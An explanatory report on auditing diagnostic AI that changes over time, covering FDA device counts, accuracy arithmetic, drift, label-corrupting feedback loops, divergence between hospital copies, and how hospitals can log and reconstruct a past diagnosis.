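# Auditing diagnostic AI that keeps changing, and resolving its disagreements with clinicians

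## Diagnostic systems that change, and what an audit asks of them

Diagnostic AI systems take in a patient's medical data, such as scans, records or symptoms, and estimate what disease the patient may have. Most work on these systems is in imaging. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices before companies may sell them, keeps a public list of devices that use AI. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries in September 2026, including 1,230 in radiology and 154 in cardiology. Some of the listed devices do not diagnose disease. According to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs, the FDA finds devices by searching public authorisation summaries for AI-related terms and warns that the list is not comprehensive.

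Regulators built their methods around products, such as drugs, that stay the same after approval. Software usually changes as manufacturers retrain models, and its inputs change as hospitals replace scanners and the mix of patients shifts. An audit is a structured examination of whether a system performs as claimed for its intended use, carried out by someone able to report failure. Auditing such software is difficult because the system in use next year may differ from the one the auditor examined.

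### From a scan to a decision

In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built research classifiers to detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, on chest X-rays. Four authorised devices already sorted X-rays for this condition at the time. A neural network passes small filters over the image's grid of pixel values, first picking up simple features such as edges and then, layer by layer, combining them into larger patterns. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of pneumothorax. Wu and colleagues trained five copies of the network from different random starting points and averaged their outputs.

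That score is only one step toward a diagnosis. Somebody has to choose a threshold, say 0.5, above which the software flags the image. In a product meant for sorting, the flag moves the X-ray up the radiologist's queue. The radiologist reads it and writes a report, and a doctor who also knows how breathless the patient is decides whether to treat. Any of these steps can go wrong. For example, a good score is of little use if the threshold is badly chosen, and a correct flag doesn't help the patient if nobody opens the image for three hours.

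A diagnostic system can combine a large language model, which is trained on text to produce text, with a database of guidelines or patient records. The clinician types a description of the case, and the software searches the database for relevant passages. It sends these to the model with the question and a set of standing instructions, called the prompt. The model then writes an answer, which may be a paragraph or a ranked list of diseases, often with no single score or threshold. If a specialist society revises its guideline and someone loads the new text, the answer can change even though nobody has changed the model.

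The FDA addressed such systems in August 2026 in a non-binding discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the agency's concern that these devices accept open-ended inputs, give variable outputs to similar inputs, and change whenever someone alters the model, prompts, guardrails or interface. Many also run on another company's model, which that company may change on its own schedule. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, notes that the FDA therefore proposes to evaluate "the final user-facing device, as configured" and not only the underlying model. An auditor needs a similarly broad definition of "version": the exact combination of model, database, prompts,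 thresholds and surrounding software that produced an output.

Published accounts conflict on whether the FDA has authorised any language-model device. Mesko writes that it had authorised none as of September 2026, but UpDoc (2026) announced clearance of medical software with "patient-facing large language models", and Innolitics dates that clearance to December 2025. FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* may explain the discrepancy. In July 2025 its page still left the identification of language-model devices to a future update, so a count taken from the list could easily miss one. In any case, UpDoc's software does not diagnose. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes software that gives insulin instructions to adults already diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. The law firm Steptoe's commentary, *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, adds that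 a locked algorithm sets the dose while the language model handles the conversation.

### Locked, adaptive and periodically updated

A locked system has parameters that its maker fixed before use, and it gives the same result for the same input until someone installs a new version. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms defines it similarly. Fixed parameters alone do not guarantee the same result, because a language model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question in different ways.

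An adaptive system keeps learning from new data after deployment, and its behaviour changes as a result. The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, divides this process into two stages. First the algorithm learns, for instance from cases newly added to its training database, and then the changed version goes into use. The same X-ray may therefore get a different score after an update. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023) point out in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* that copies of a system can also become different from each other. If two hospitals install the same product and each copy learns from local patients, the hospitals will eventually have different systems with the same name.

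In a periodic update, the manufacturer retrains or recalibrates the model and chooses when to release the new version. The system is locked between releases.

Terms such as "adaptive" and "continuous" are used loosely enough to mislead. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies "adaptive" to both continuous learning and scheduled updates, though it stresses that the two carry different risks. Marketing language is even looser. When Bayesian Health (2026) announced a "continuous" AI monitor for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, it meant that the software watches patients all the time, which a locked system can also do. Yesil Science's headline *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) may likewise refer only to updates that the regulator agreed to in advance. An auditor should ask the manufacturer what changes, when,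 and who decides.

### How often authorised devices change

For years, regulators typically approved locked systems, not adaptive ones. The FDA wrote in 2019 that the devices it had authorised were typically locked. Hatherley and Sparrow reported in 2023 that approvals had so far been limited to locked systems, and Wu and colleagues described the same position in 2024.

Wu and colleagues also used FDA authorisations to count updates. Most devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, its "predicate". A filing that names the company's own earlier product as the predicate is probably an update, so the researchers counted an authorisation as an update if the device and its predicate came from the same manufacturer, carried the same FDA product code and both used AI. They began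 with the 521 authorisations on the FDA's list in October 2022 and added 46 later ones, up to July 2023, that cited a listed device as predicate. These 567 authorisations covered 416 distinct devices.

Of those 416, 101 had at least one reported update, but only six (about 1.4% of the 416) reported retraining on new data. Many more (55) gained a new or additional prediction, as when a wrist fracture detector expanded to ankles and elbows. Updates also let 21 devices accept new kinds of input, changed the model design in 13, and made changes unrelated to the model, such as a new screen layout, in 37 (one device can fall into several groups). The median time between an authorisation and the next update was 17 months. After correcting for newer devices having had less time to receive an update, Wu and colleagues estimated that 20% of devices get some kind of update within two years and about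 35% within seven. The estimate for retraining levels off at 1.7%.

These figures are probably too low. They rely on what manufacturers chose to disclose in public documents, and manufacturers reported changes to the model for 22 devices without saying what they were ("improved quality of algorithms", for example). Even if all 22 involved retraining, the total would be 28 of 416 devices, still under 7%. Changes too minor to require a new filing would not appear at all. The six reports of retraining also lacked detail. Three omitted the amount of data, and another gave only "400 scans".

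As of late 2026, the list has nearly tripled from the 567 authorisations in the study. Mesko's tally sorts entries by year, specialty and route to market, but not by whether they are locked or adaptive, so it can't show whether the study's findings still hold. Lee and colleagues, describing American practice in February 2026, write of bounded updates that the manufacturer specifies beforehand, not of systems that learn freely in use. The study's count of retrained devices is now less reliable than its claim about locking, because a manufacturer can retrain a model without filing again under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), in which the regulator authorises certain changes in advance. Repeating the 2024 study today by the same method would miss those updates. An auditor can reasonably start by assuming that a system is locked but replaced from time to time, perhaps more often than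 the public record shows.

### Accuracy, worked through 1,000 patients

Suppose a hospital runs the pneumothorax classifier on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

| | Pneumothorax | No pneumothorax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the test flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the test clears, here 855 of 950, also 90%. A radiologist who sees a flag also needs to know how likely it is to be right, which neither figure gives. This is the positive predictive value, here 45 of 140, or 32%. About two in three flags are therefore false alarms, even though sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

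The reason is that healthy patients are so numerous. In general,

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)],

where prevalence is the share of tested patients who have the disease. Bayesian Health gives a real contrast for sepsis: a prevalence of 2 to 4% across acute care, against 20 to 40% among patients whom clinicians already suspect of having it. Put a 90%/90% test into the formula at 3% prevalence and 22% of flags are right. At 30% prevalence, 79% are. The software is identical in the two cases, so a predictive value from one ward should not travel to another without a fresh calculation.

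Changing the threshold changes all of these figures. If the hospital lowers it, the system might catch 48 of the 50 cases and wrongly flag 190 healthy patients instead of 95. Sensitivity then rises to 96%, specificity falls to 80%, and only one flag in five is correct. The model's parameters have not changed, so the description of a version should include the threshold. Researchers who want a measure that does not depend on the threshold often report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The classifiers of Wu and colleagues reached between 0.85 and 0.88 on images from the hospital that had supplied their training data, but single copies that differed only in their random starting point varied by up to 0.056.

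A system can rank patients well and still give them the wrong probabilities. If every score were halved, the AUC would not change, but a patient with a true risk of 40% would be given 20%, and a threshold of 0.5 would miss many sick patients. Such a system is poorly calibrated. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should have the disease. A crude first check is to add up the probabilities for all 1,000 patients. In a calibrated system the sum will be close to 50, the number who have the disease, though errors that cancel out can also produce a sum of 50.

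All of this assumes that someone knows which 50 patients were ill. The reference standard is the best available evidence of the true diagnosis, which for a suspected pneumothorax might be a CT scan or the patient's later course. It needs as much scrutiny as the system does. If the reference is one radiologist's report, the audit counts every disagreement with that radiologist as the system's error, even when the radiologist was wrong. And if the hospital sends only flagged patients for CT, the audit counts the five missed cases as healthy, and sensitivity appears to be 100%.

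### What an audit must answer, and who can carry it out

An auditor first has to establish which version produced the results. The name "the pneumothorax tool" doesn't identify the version if the vendor released a new model in March and the hospital changed the threshold in June. The auditor then has to establish which patients were included. The intended use may cover adults with standing X-rays, while the emergency department uses the tool on everyone, including people lying on trolleys. Accuracy figures mean little until the version and patients are known. The auditor also needs the counts behind the percentages, since 90% sensitivity from 50 cases is based on just five misses.

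An audit also has to compare the system's accuracy with a baseline, such as the previous version or radiologists working without the tool. Comparing patients' health with and without the system would be more informative, but this is rarely done. In *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, Shroff (2026) reports that of 1,357 authorised devices, 34 were linked to registered prospective trials and three had been evaluated on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or readmission. Finally, before the test begins, the audit plan has to name someone with the authority to switch the system off or restore the earlier version, and specify what result would require them to do so.

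Audit is related to monitoring and assurance but differs from both. Monitoring is the regular collection and analysis of data on a system in use. It can show that the share of flagged X-rays doubled in May, and auditors may then find out why. Assurance is all the evidence and oversight that justifies relying on the system, including the manufacturer's tests, the regulator's review, monitoring, staff training and any audits. A hospital that monitors a system closely can still have weak assurance if nobody has the authority to act on the results.

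Who should do the auditing depends partly on access. The manufacturer knows the training data and can rerun old versions, but it also sells the product, and Hatherley and Sparrow record criticism of the FDA's 2019 proposal for suggesting that manufacturers might monitor their own systems. The hospital has the patients, the local scanners and the eventual diagnoses, but it usually can't inspect the model's inner workings. Lee and colleagues also warn that close monitoring may succeed mainly in well-resourced institutions, because the capacity for it is unevenly spread. A regulator can demand documents and refuse authorisation, but it mostly sees evidence that the manufacturer assembled.

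An independent body, such as a university group or a testing organisation, has less reason to want a particular answer. According to Innolitics, the FDA's 2026 discussion paper calls for the experts who judge a generative device's answers to be independent of both the company selling the device and the developer of the underlying model. But an outside auditor still needs the hospital's cases and the manufacturer's version history. If a contract withholds either, the auditor may be unable to answer the first question, which version of the system is being audited.

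## Why a single audit does not stay valid

Even if an auditor establishes the version, the patients and the counts exactly, the result holds only for that version and those patients. The version in use and the patients it is used on can both change within months. The system can also alter the records that its next version will learn from, because clinicians act on its outputs and then write down what happened.

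### Retraining and forgetting

The pneumothorax classifier's parameters are the numbers that determine what each filter responds to. During training, software scores an X-ray, compares the score with a label giving the true diagnosis, and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. Retraining repeats this with new images. Every image passes through the same filters, so an adjustment that corrects one X-ray's score also changes the scores of others. An X-ray that scored 0.52 in March may score 0.47 in April, and with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier would no longer flag it.

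Sometimes new learning overwrites old learning, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the classifier was originally trained mostly on images of standing adults, and the manufacturer retrains it only on images from an intensive care unit, where patients lie down and trapped air collects in a different part of the chest. Each adjustment reduces the error on patients lying down, but the new data include no standing patients, so the training doesn't correct adjustments that increase the error on them. After enough adjustments, the classifier may miss cases in standing patients that it used to catch. Hatherley and Sparrow warn that this can make an adaptive system's performance collapse suddenly. They also point out that an attacker who tampers with a locked system's inputs can affect only individual outputs, whereas tampering with the data an adaptive system learns from can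 affect all its later outputs.

Overall accuracy can hide such losses. Suppose a manufacturer tests the old and new versions on the same 10,000 patients, 9,000 in group A and 1,000 in group B.

| | Group A (9,000) | Group B (1,000) | All (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before update | 8,100 (90%) | 900 (90%) | 9,000 (90.0%) |
| Correct after update | 8,280 (92%) | 800 (80%) | 9,080 (90.8%) |

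Overall accuracy rises by 0.8 points even though group B's accuracy falls by 10 points and its errors double from 100 to 200. Each group's change is weighted by its share of patients: 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 0.8. With these shares, group B could lose almost 18 points before the overall figure fell. Group B might be patients scanned lying down, people from one ethnic group, or everyone at the smallest hospital. Measuring each group separately would reveal the loss, but only if someone thought of group B beforehand and tested enough of its members.

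### Databases and suppliers

In cancer genetics, a revised database can change a patient's result. A laboratory may, for example, find a rare variant in a tumour's DNA. Software looks it up in ClinVar or CIViC, two databases that record what variants mean for patients, and a language model drafts a report. In January the database lists the variant as of uncertain significance. By June, curators have added a new experiment and reclassified the variant as harmful. The software now produces a different report for the same tumour, and an audit in January would have tested only the earlier one.

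These databases also contradict each other. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026) write in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* that differences in curation and conflicting findings lead to inconsistent classifications, which can carry over into predictions and clinical recommendations. They doubt that better language models will solve this, since those models may retrieve and combine the same conflicting evidence.

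A different problem arises when a supplier changes its model. A symptom checker may send each case to a model that another company runs, and the manufacturer will have written the prompt and surrounding software to suit that model. Suppose the old model listed the most urgent disease first, and the software highlights the first item. The supplier then releases a model that lists the most probable disease first. For a patient with chest pain, the clinician may now see "muscle strain" highlighted and "heart attack" in third place, even if the new model is better at medicine.

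*An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* describes the same problem in cloud services such as image recognition, where updates meant to improve the service can cause unexpected errors in software that calls it. It criticises developers for judging updates only by aggregate performance. If the old version was right in 900 of 1,000 cases and the new one is right in 920, the new version may have corrected 60 old errors and introduced 40 new ones. Clinicians who had learned when to distrust the old version would have no experience of the 40 new errors.

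### Changes around a locked system

A locked system can lose accuracy without any change to its parameters, database or supplier. One cause is covariate shift, in which the mix of patients or images changes but the relation between image and disease stays the same, as when a new scanner produces sharper images. Another is concept drift, in which the relation itself changes. For example, if a specialist society widens the definition of a disease, some patients whom the system correctly cleared last year now count as missed cases.

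The first wave of COVID-19 changed the pattern of sepsis alerts so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). An earlier system used Google searches to estimate how much flu was circulating. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* (2018) recounts that it worked well at first, but nobody updated it as people's search habits changed, and it began to overestimate.

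A change in record-keeping can also make a model perform worse. In 2008 the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center replaced its electronic record system, and researchers who tested models on its intensive care data found an extreme drop in AUC that year. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) used data from the same hospital but first matched the old system's fields to the new one's, and found no such drop. This suggests that much of the drop came from how the hospital stored its measurements, not from changes in its patients.

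Calibration can also drift even when the model is locked. Lee and colleagues cite a documented case in models that estimate the risk of acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function). *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that every prediction model has an expiry date, usually unstated, because populations, treatments and measurements change.

### False alarms that confirm themselves

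The pneumothorax classifier might flag a skin fold by mistake. The radiologist sees a faint line that could be the fold or the edge of a collapsed lung, and reports a small pneumothorax because of the flag. The hospital's database stores the case as positive. A year later the manufacturer retrains the classifier on these reports, with the skin fold labeled as a pneumothorax. The new version flags similar folds more confidently, and radiologists report more of them as pneumothorax.

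Medicine had feedback loops like this before diagnostic software. Studies of diagnosed cases shape what doctors believe about a disease, and those beliefs shape whom they diagnose next. *Feedback Loop Failure Modes in Medical Diagnosis* describes how this can perpetuate errors when some cases are more likely than others to be diagnosed correctly. Software may speed up the process, since one mistaken pattern can reach every hospital that uses the product.

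Adam and colleagues simulated the software version with 31,269 patient records from Beth Israel's intensive care units. Their models predicted which patients would die, and about 10% did. The researchers assumed that when a model wrongly predicts death and the doctor believes it, the doctor gives pain relief instead of treatment that could save the patient, and the patient dies. If the model wrongly predicts survival for a patient who will die regardless of treatment, the doctor treats the patient, who still dies, so this error does not change the recorded outcome.

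The researchers set the model's threshold so that it wrongly predicted death for 20% of survivors (a false positive rate of 20%). They then applied the model to a new batch of patients. Whenever it predicted death for a survivor, they changed that patient's label to "died". They updated the model with the altered batch, reset the threshold using all the data gathered so far, and measured the false positive rate on separate patients whose labels they had not changed. Then they repeated the process with the next batch.

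Of 1,000 new patients, 100 die and 900 would survive, but the model wrongly predicts death for 180 of the 900. If the doctors follow every prediction, the hospital records 280 deaths, 180 of them due to the model's errors. An auditor who scored the model against these records would find no false alarms.

In one experiment, the researchers repeatedly updated a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted measurements. Its false positive rate kept rising, but its AUC stayed stable because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, and the ranking hardly changed. The corrupted labels shifted the boundary between predicted death and predicted survival, so the model predicted death for more and more patients who survived. Resetting the threshold didn't fix this, because the researchers reset it using records that already counted many false alarms as deaths. Calibration also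 got worse.

The error rate rose fastest when each update took a single step using only the newest batch, and most slowly when the updates also drew on the original training data. Earlier researchers had found that retraining on the past year's data worked best after the 2008 change of record system, but under the feedback loop it was one of the worst methods. Remedies for drift can therefore make a feedback loop worse, especially in a system that learns mainly from its latest cases.

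Adam and colleagues also looked for ways to slow the loop. The loop weakened considerably when the simulated clinicians followed only some of the predictions. Retraining without any of the cases the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing exactly the mislabelled ones, which a real hospital could not identify. Removing only the flagged cases with the lowest scores did worse than removing positive cases at random.

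A follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2022), examined choices that developers can control. The threshold that maximised a common accuracy measure at launch gave the model a false positive rate of 19%. A threshold with a 9% rate performed better on average after the first few years of updates. The paper also warns auditors that a silent trial, in which a system runs on real patients but clinicians do not see its outputs, cannot reveal the loop because nobody acts on the outputs.

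Both papers simulate a worst case, since doctors don't follow every prediction and a wrong prediction of death doesn't always kill the patient. The simulations also concern death, which a prediction can help cause, whereas wrongly flagging a pneumothorax on an X-ray doesn't cause one. For diagnosis, the danger is mainly that the system's errors enter the records. A hospital can break the loop by labeling cases with evidence that doesn't depend on the system's output, such as a CT scan read by someone who hasn't seen the flag.

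### Warnings that succeed and look wrong

Correct outputs can also distort the records. Suppose a system warns that 100 patients on a ward are about to deteriorate, and 40 of them would without help. The staff respond and prevent 20 of those cases. The records show 100 warnings and 20 deteriorations, so the share of correct warnings appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%, even though the system is as accurate as before.

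Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that this will be a general problem for prognostic models, which predict what will happen to a patient. The more a model and the treatment it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to deteriorate. The researchers therefore doubt that refitting is always the right response. In the example, a model refitted to the new records would estimate the risk for patients of this kind at 20%, but that is their risk when staff receive a warning and act on it. If the refitted model stops warning about them, their risk goes back to 40%. Lenert and colleagues recommend including the treatment in the model along with the outcome, and watching performance closely.

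The old score influences treatment, which influences the outcome, so a new score fitted to those outcomes can be miscalibrated once it replaces the old one. Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2021) analyse this problem mathematically in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*. Hatherley and Sparrow describe a system that learned to class asthmatic patients with pneumonia as low-risk because of a true but misleading pattern in its training data. More intensive treatment of asthmatic patients could produce such a pattern.

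An auditor who sees accuracy fall after deployment can't immediately conclude that the system is getting worse. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes scenarios in order of difficulty. In the easiest, only flagged patients receive a new treatment. In the hardest, some unflagged patients also receive treatment they would not have received before, perhaps because the standard of care has changed or the hospital has introduced another AI tool. Comparing flagged with unflagged patients then no longer isolates the effect of the alerts.

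Stable accuracy does not prove that a model is safe either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies cases in which a model stays accurate after deployment while its use harms patients. For example, a model that predicts death could lead doctors to withhold treatment, and the resulting deaths would make its predictions come true. The paper also finds that when a model becomes worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, this may be a sign that its use is helping.

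### Tests closer to practice

In 2018, *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* noted that nobody had yet observed such loops in healthcare, though they had appeared in predictive policing. Later work has come closer to hospital practice, but much of it still relies on simulation.

HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023) reports a study by Akhil Vaid and colleagues that used data from 130,000 real critical care admissions in two health systems. The researchers simulated how clinicians responded to predictive models and how well the treatment worked. A model that predicted death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after retraining. The researchers also simulated hospitals that either introduce a model for acute kidney injury and later develop one for death, or use both at once. Kidney injury can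 contribute to death, so treatment prompted by one model can change the outcomes from which the other learns. An auditor of one system therefore needs to know which other systems the hospital was using.

In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) studied CHARTwatch, a system that since October 2020 has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients on its medical wards. The team surveyed clinicians and reviewed patient records for 100 consecutive alerts to estimate how often an alert prevented a bad outcome. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts, and whether they agreed was associated with what they did next. The team then used these observations to simulate retraining.

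The researchers estimated that contaminated outcomes would reduce CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2% at any single retraining, though the losses would add up over time. This is much milder than the worst case in the earlier simulations and probably a better guide to an ordinary ward. In the simulation closest to the hospital's experience, alerts saved only about one patient in ten, so relatively few outcomes changed. But the estimate comes from one hospital and 100 alerts, and the main measure was AUC, which stayed stable in the 2020 simulation while false alarms multiplied. The researchers suggest excluding patients who had an alert but no bad outcome from the retraining data. That would also discard genuine false alarms, which the next version should learn from.

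### Copies that diverge between hospitals

The changes described so far happen over time, which Hatherley and Sparrow call diachronic evolution. Hospitals' copies of a system can also come to differ from one another because each learns from local patients, which they call synchronic variation. An audit of one hospital's copy is then weak evidence about another's, even on the same day.

This multiplies the work, because thirty hospitals whose copies update monthly produce 360 versions a year. Hatherley and Sparrow add that the more copies there are, the more likely it is that one will go badly wrong and undermine support for the rest. If each of 50 copies had a 2% chance of serious failure in a year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

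Manufacturers can prevent the divergence with federated learning, in which hospitals help train a shared model but keep their own data. Every site then has the same version, so one technical evaluation can cover them all. The hospitals have to pay for computing equipment and store their data in compatible formats, and some cannot afford to. They also lose some of the benefit of local learning, because a model tuned to one hospital's patients may serve those patients better than a shared one. Hatherley and Sparrow see a conflict between accuracy for particular patients and equal care across hospitals, and they do not think designers can avoid it.

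A locked product can also perform differently between hospitals. Its parameters are identical everywhere, but the scanners, patients and local thresholds may not be.

### Whether to freeze the system

One response is to forbid changes after approval. *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2019) describes the dilemma for a regulator that has found a system safe and effective. If the regulator authorises only the version it examined, the system may become outdated and patients may miss improvements, but if it also allows the system to learn and adapt, patients may face risks that did not exist at the time of the review.

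Babic and colleagues argue that focusing on whether a system is locked or adaptive, as the FDA's 2019 proposal does, misses the central risks: concept drift, covariate shift and instability, in which similar inputs can get very different outputs. The first two can affect a locked system as much as an adaptive one, and fixing a model's parameters does not make an unstable model stable. They recommend that regulators and others cooperate to continuously monitor how systems work in different and changing settings. The argument is largely persuasive, but locking does remove one source of change and leaves an auditor fewer versions to examine.

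Freezing a model can also measurably harm patients. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, a model trained on the earliest records and never updated did much worse than one that kept learning from correct labels. The frozen model did better only when the updates used corrupted labels. *Real world deployment of a pancreatic cancer risk model*, published in January 2026, gives an example from real records. It compares the original model with one refitted to patients from 2018 and 2019, and tests both on patients from 2020.

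With the best-performing method of filling in missing data, the original model's 2,877 highest-risk patients included 46 of the 253 people with pancreatic cancer, and the refitted model's 2,877 included 60. The C-index, a measure of ranking similar to AUC, rose only slightly, from 0.84 to 0.85. When missing data were not filled in, it rose much more, from 0.69 to 0.81, but that comparison included just 49 cancers. Filling in the missing data raised the original model's C-index from 0.69 to 0.84 without refitting, although on a larger group of patients. A hospital may therefore sometimes gain more from better data handling than from a new model.

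A frozen model can stay accurate for years. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* tested a model for Scotland's health service that used data up to May 2014. Its accuracy did not fall by a statistically significant amount at any of five later dates up to May 2017. Each patient's score still had to be recalculated as new information arrived, because old scores became less accurate. Lee and colleagues, comparing Europe with America, warn that Europe's stricter checks before release could leave outdated models in use. The harm from this depends on how quickly each setting changes.

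Updating can also fail because there are too few new cases. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* tested a score on four successive national populations and found that its performance did not inevitably decay, but was not guaranteed to stay stable either. Refitting many parameters could make the score worse when the new data contained too few suicide attempts to estimate them reliably. A hospital that sees only a few cases of a disease each year may therefore do better to recalibrate a model's probabilities than to retrain the whole model.

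## Reconstructing and explaining a past diagnosis

Suppose a woman with chest pain had an X-ray in February. The hospital's software gave it a pneumothorax score of 0.47, just under the threshold of 0.5, so it didn't flag the scan. A language model then used the score, her medical record and some guideline passages to draft a note that read "no urgent finding". A radiologist agreed with the draft, and a doctor sent her home. Her lung collapsed further that night, and she suffered lasting harm. In October, after the manufacturer has updated the system four times, she asks why it cleared her scan.

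To answer her question, the hospital has to reconstruct the February version of the software. An auditor could run her X-ray through the current version in seconds, but the result would not explain the February one. A new score of 0.58 might mean that an update corrected the fault, or only that scores in general have risen. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* defines accountability as the degree to which every decision is traceable to a specific model version.

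### What the hospital must have kept

| Item | What its loss makes impossible |
|---|---|
| Original image and the parts of her record that the software used | Rerunning the case at all |
| Preprocessing code and software libraries | Knowing whether a changed score comes from the model or from the way the image reached it |
| Model parameters | Testing the version that cleared her and not a later one |
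| Database snapshot | Checking whether the note followed the guideline text of February |
| Prompt | Separating the model's error from a bad instruction |
| Threshold | Knowing whether 0.47 counted as a flag |
| Random seed and related settings | Reproducing the exact wording of the note |
| Original output | Confirming that the rerun matches what happened |
| What the clinicians saw and did, with times | Judging whether the output affected her care |

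Reconstructing a past diagnosis requires the preprocessing code as well as the model file. Before an X-ray reaches the classifier, this code shrinks it and adjusts its brightness, and a line one or two pixels wide may disappear. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, found that different libraries of PyTorch, a common tool for running neural networks, processed images differently and gave inconsistent results.

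The random seed is the number that starts a sequence of random choices, such as a language model's choice of words. If the hospital didn't keep it, an auditor can still run the February version 100 times on her case. If 97 of the drafts contain "no urgent finding", the system would nearly always have failed her, but if only 30 do, she was partly unlucky. Rerunning the system doesn't recover the draft that the radiologist read, so the hospital also needs the original text.

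The clinicians' actions matter because a clinician, not the software, sent her home. If the radiologist signed the report at 14:02 and first opened the software's draft at 14:05, the draft can't have caused the mistake in the report.

Once the rebuilt version gives 0.47 again, the auditor can change one element at a time. Using a higher-resolution image might raise the score to 0.61, which would suggest that shrinking the image had lowered it. Replacing February's guideline text with June's might change the note but not the score.

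### PACS-AI, a platform in use

PACS-AI is open-source software that runs imaging models on a hospital's own computers and shows the results in the viewer where clinicians read scans. Its developers, Kadoury and colleagues, report that it is installed at six hospitals. The heart institutes in Montreal and Ottawa run models on new patients, while the other four mainly analyse old images.

For every run, the platform logs the inputs, outputs, times, model version and the clinician's interaction with the result. Each model comes in a container, packaged with the libraries it needs. If a model does not run, the platform records why. At the Montreal Heart Institute, 92 of 607 jobs failed between 6 June and 22 July 2026, all because the imaging study lacked the type of image the model required. Without a recorded reason, an auditor might mistake a patient the software never assessed for one it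 cleared.

The developers also ship each container with ten benchmark examinations, which a hospital runs before deployment to confirm that its predictions match theirs. An auditor could use the same ten to check a container restored months later, though ten cases are too few to estimate accuracy reliably.

When Kadoury and colleagues audited their own registry, they found that several trained models were missing and that one model's label named the wrong type of imaging. None of the defective models had reached clinical display, but a registry can evidently list a model that nobody can run.

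The record of clinicians' opinions is much less complete than the record of the models. Over 13 weeks in Montreal, clinicians rated 14.9% of the reports returned. Of the 638 ratings, 78.1% were positive, and 41 of the 140 negative ones cited a missed finding. The developers acknowledge that clinicians reviewed flagged and discordant cases more often than others. If the software wrongly cleared a scan and the radiologist also cleared it, the scan would probably have no rating. The paper describes logging in routine use but doesn't describe anyone rerunning a disputed case months later.

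### ClinGuard, a proposal

A log is weak evidence if the hospital could have edited it after a complaint. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design that would make such edits detectable. The design is intended for coordinating care, such as arranging a place in a nursing facility, but a diagnostic system could keep records the same way.

ClinGuard freezes a copy of the patient data available before a language model proposes an action. It then computes the copy's hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data. It also hashes the proposal, the result of its checks and the action taken. A ledger entry stores these hashes and the hash of the previous entry. If someone rewrites entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501, and anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. In the woman's case, the frozen copy would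 show whether an earlier pneumothorax was already in her record when the software ran or someone added it the next day.

A hash can prove that a surviving file is unaltered, but nobody can rebuild a deleted file from its hash. An administrator with enough access could also replace the entire ledger and the tool that checks it. Wu, Nagori and colleagues therefore require the hospital to periodically publish the latest hash to an outside witness, keep the ledger on storage that cannot be overwritten, and give its oversight staff a separate read-only copy.

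ClinGuard has never run in live care. The researchers built the ledger and the decision records and tested them on synthetic patients and past hospital data. The connection that would write actions into a commercial record system exists only as a specification. In bench tests, adding an entry took less than 0.04 milliseconds, and checking a chain of 100,000 entries took about two-thirds of a second.

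The team also planted faults, such as an out-of-date copy of the data or an invented policy number. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in the synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in the hospital data. These rates are weak evidence of how well it would catch errors that arise naturally, because the researchers derived the faults from the checks they had built. They propose a randomised trial at Duke University's hospitals to test the system in practice.

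### Storage, deletion and hosted models

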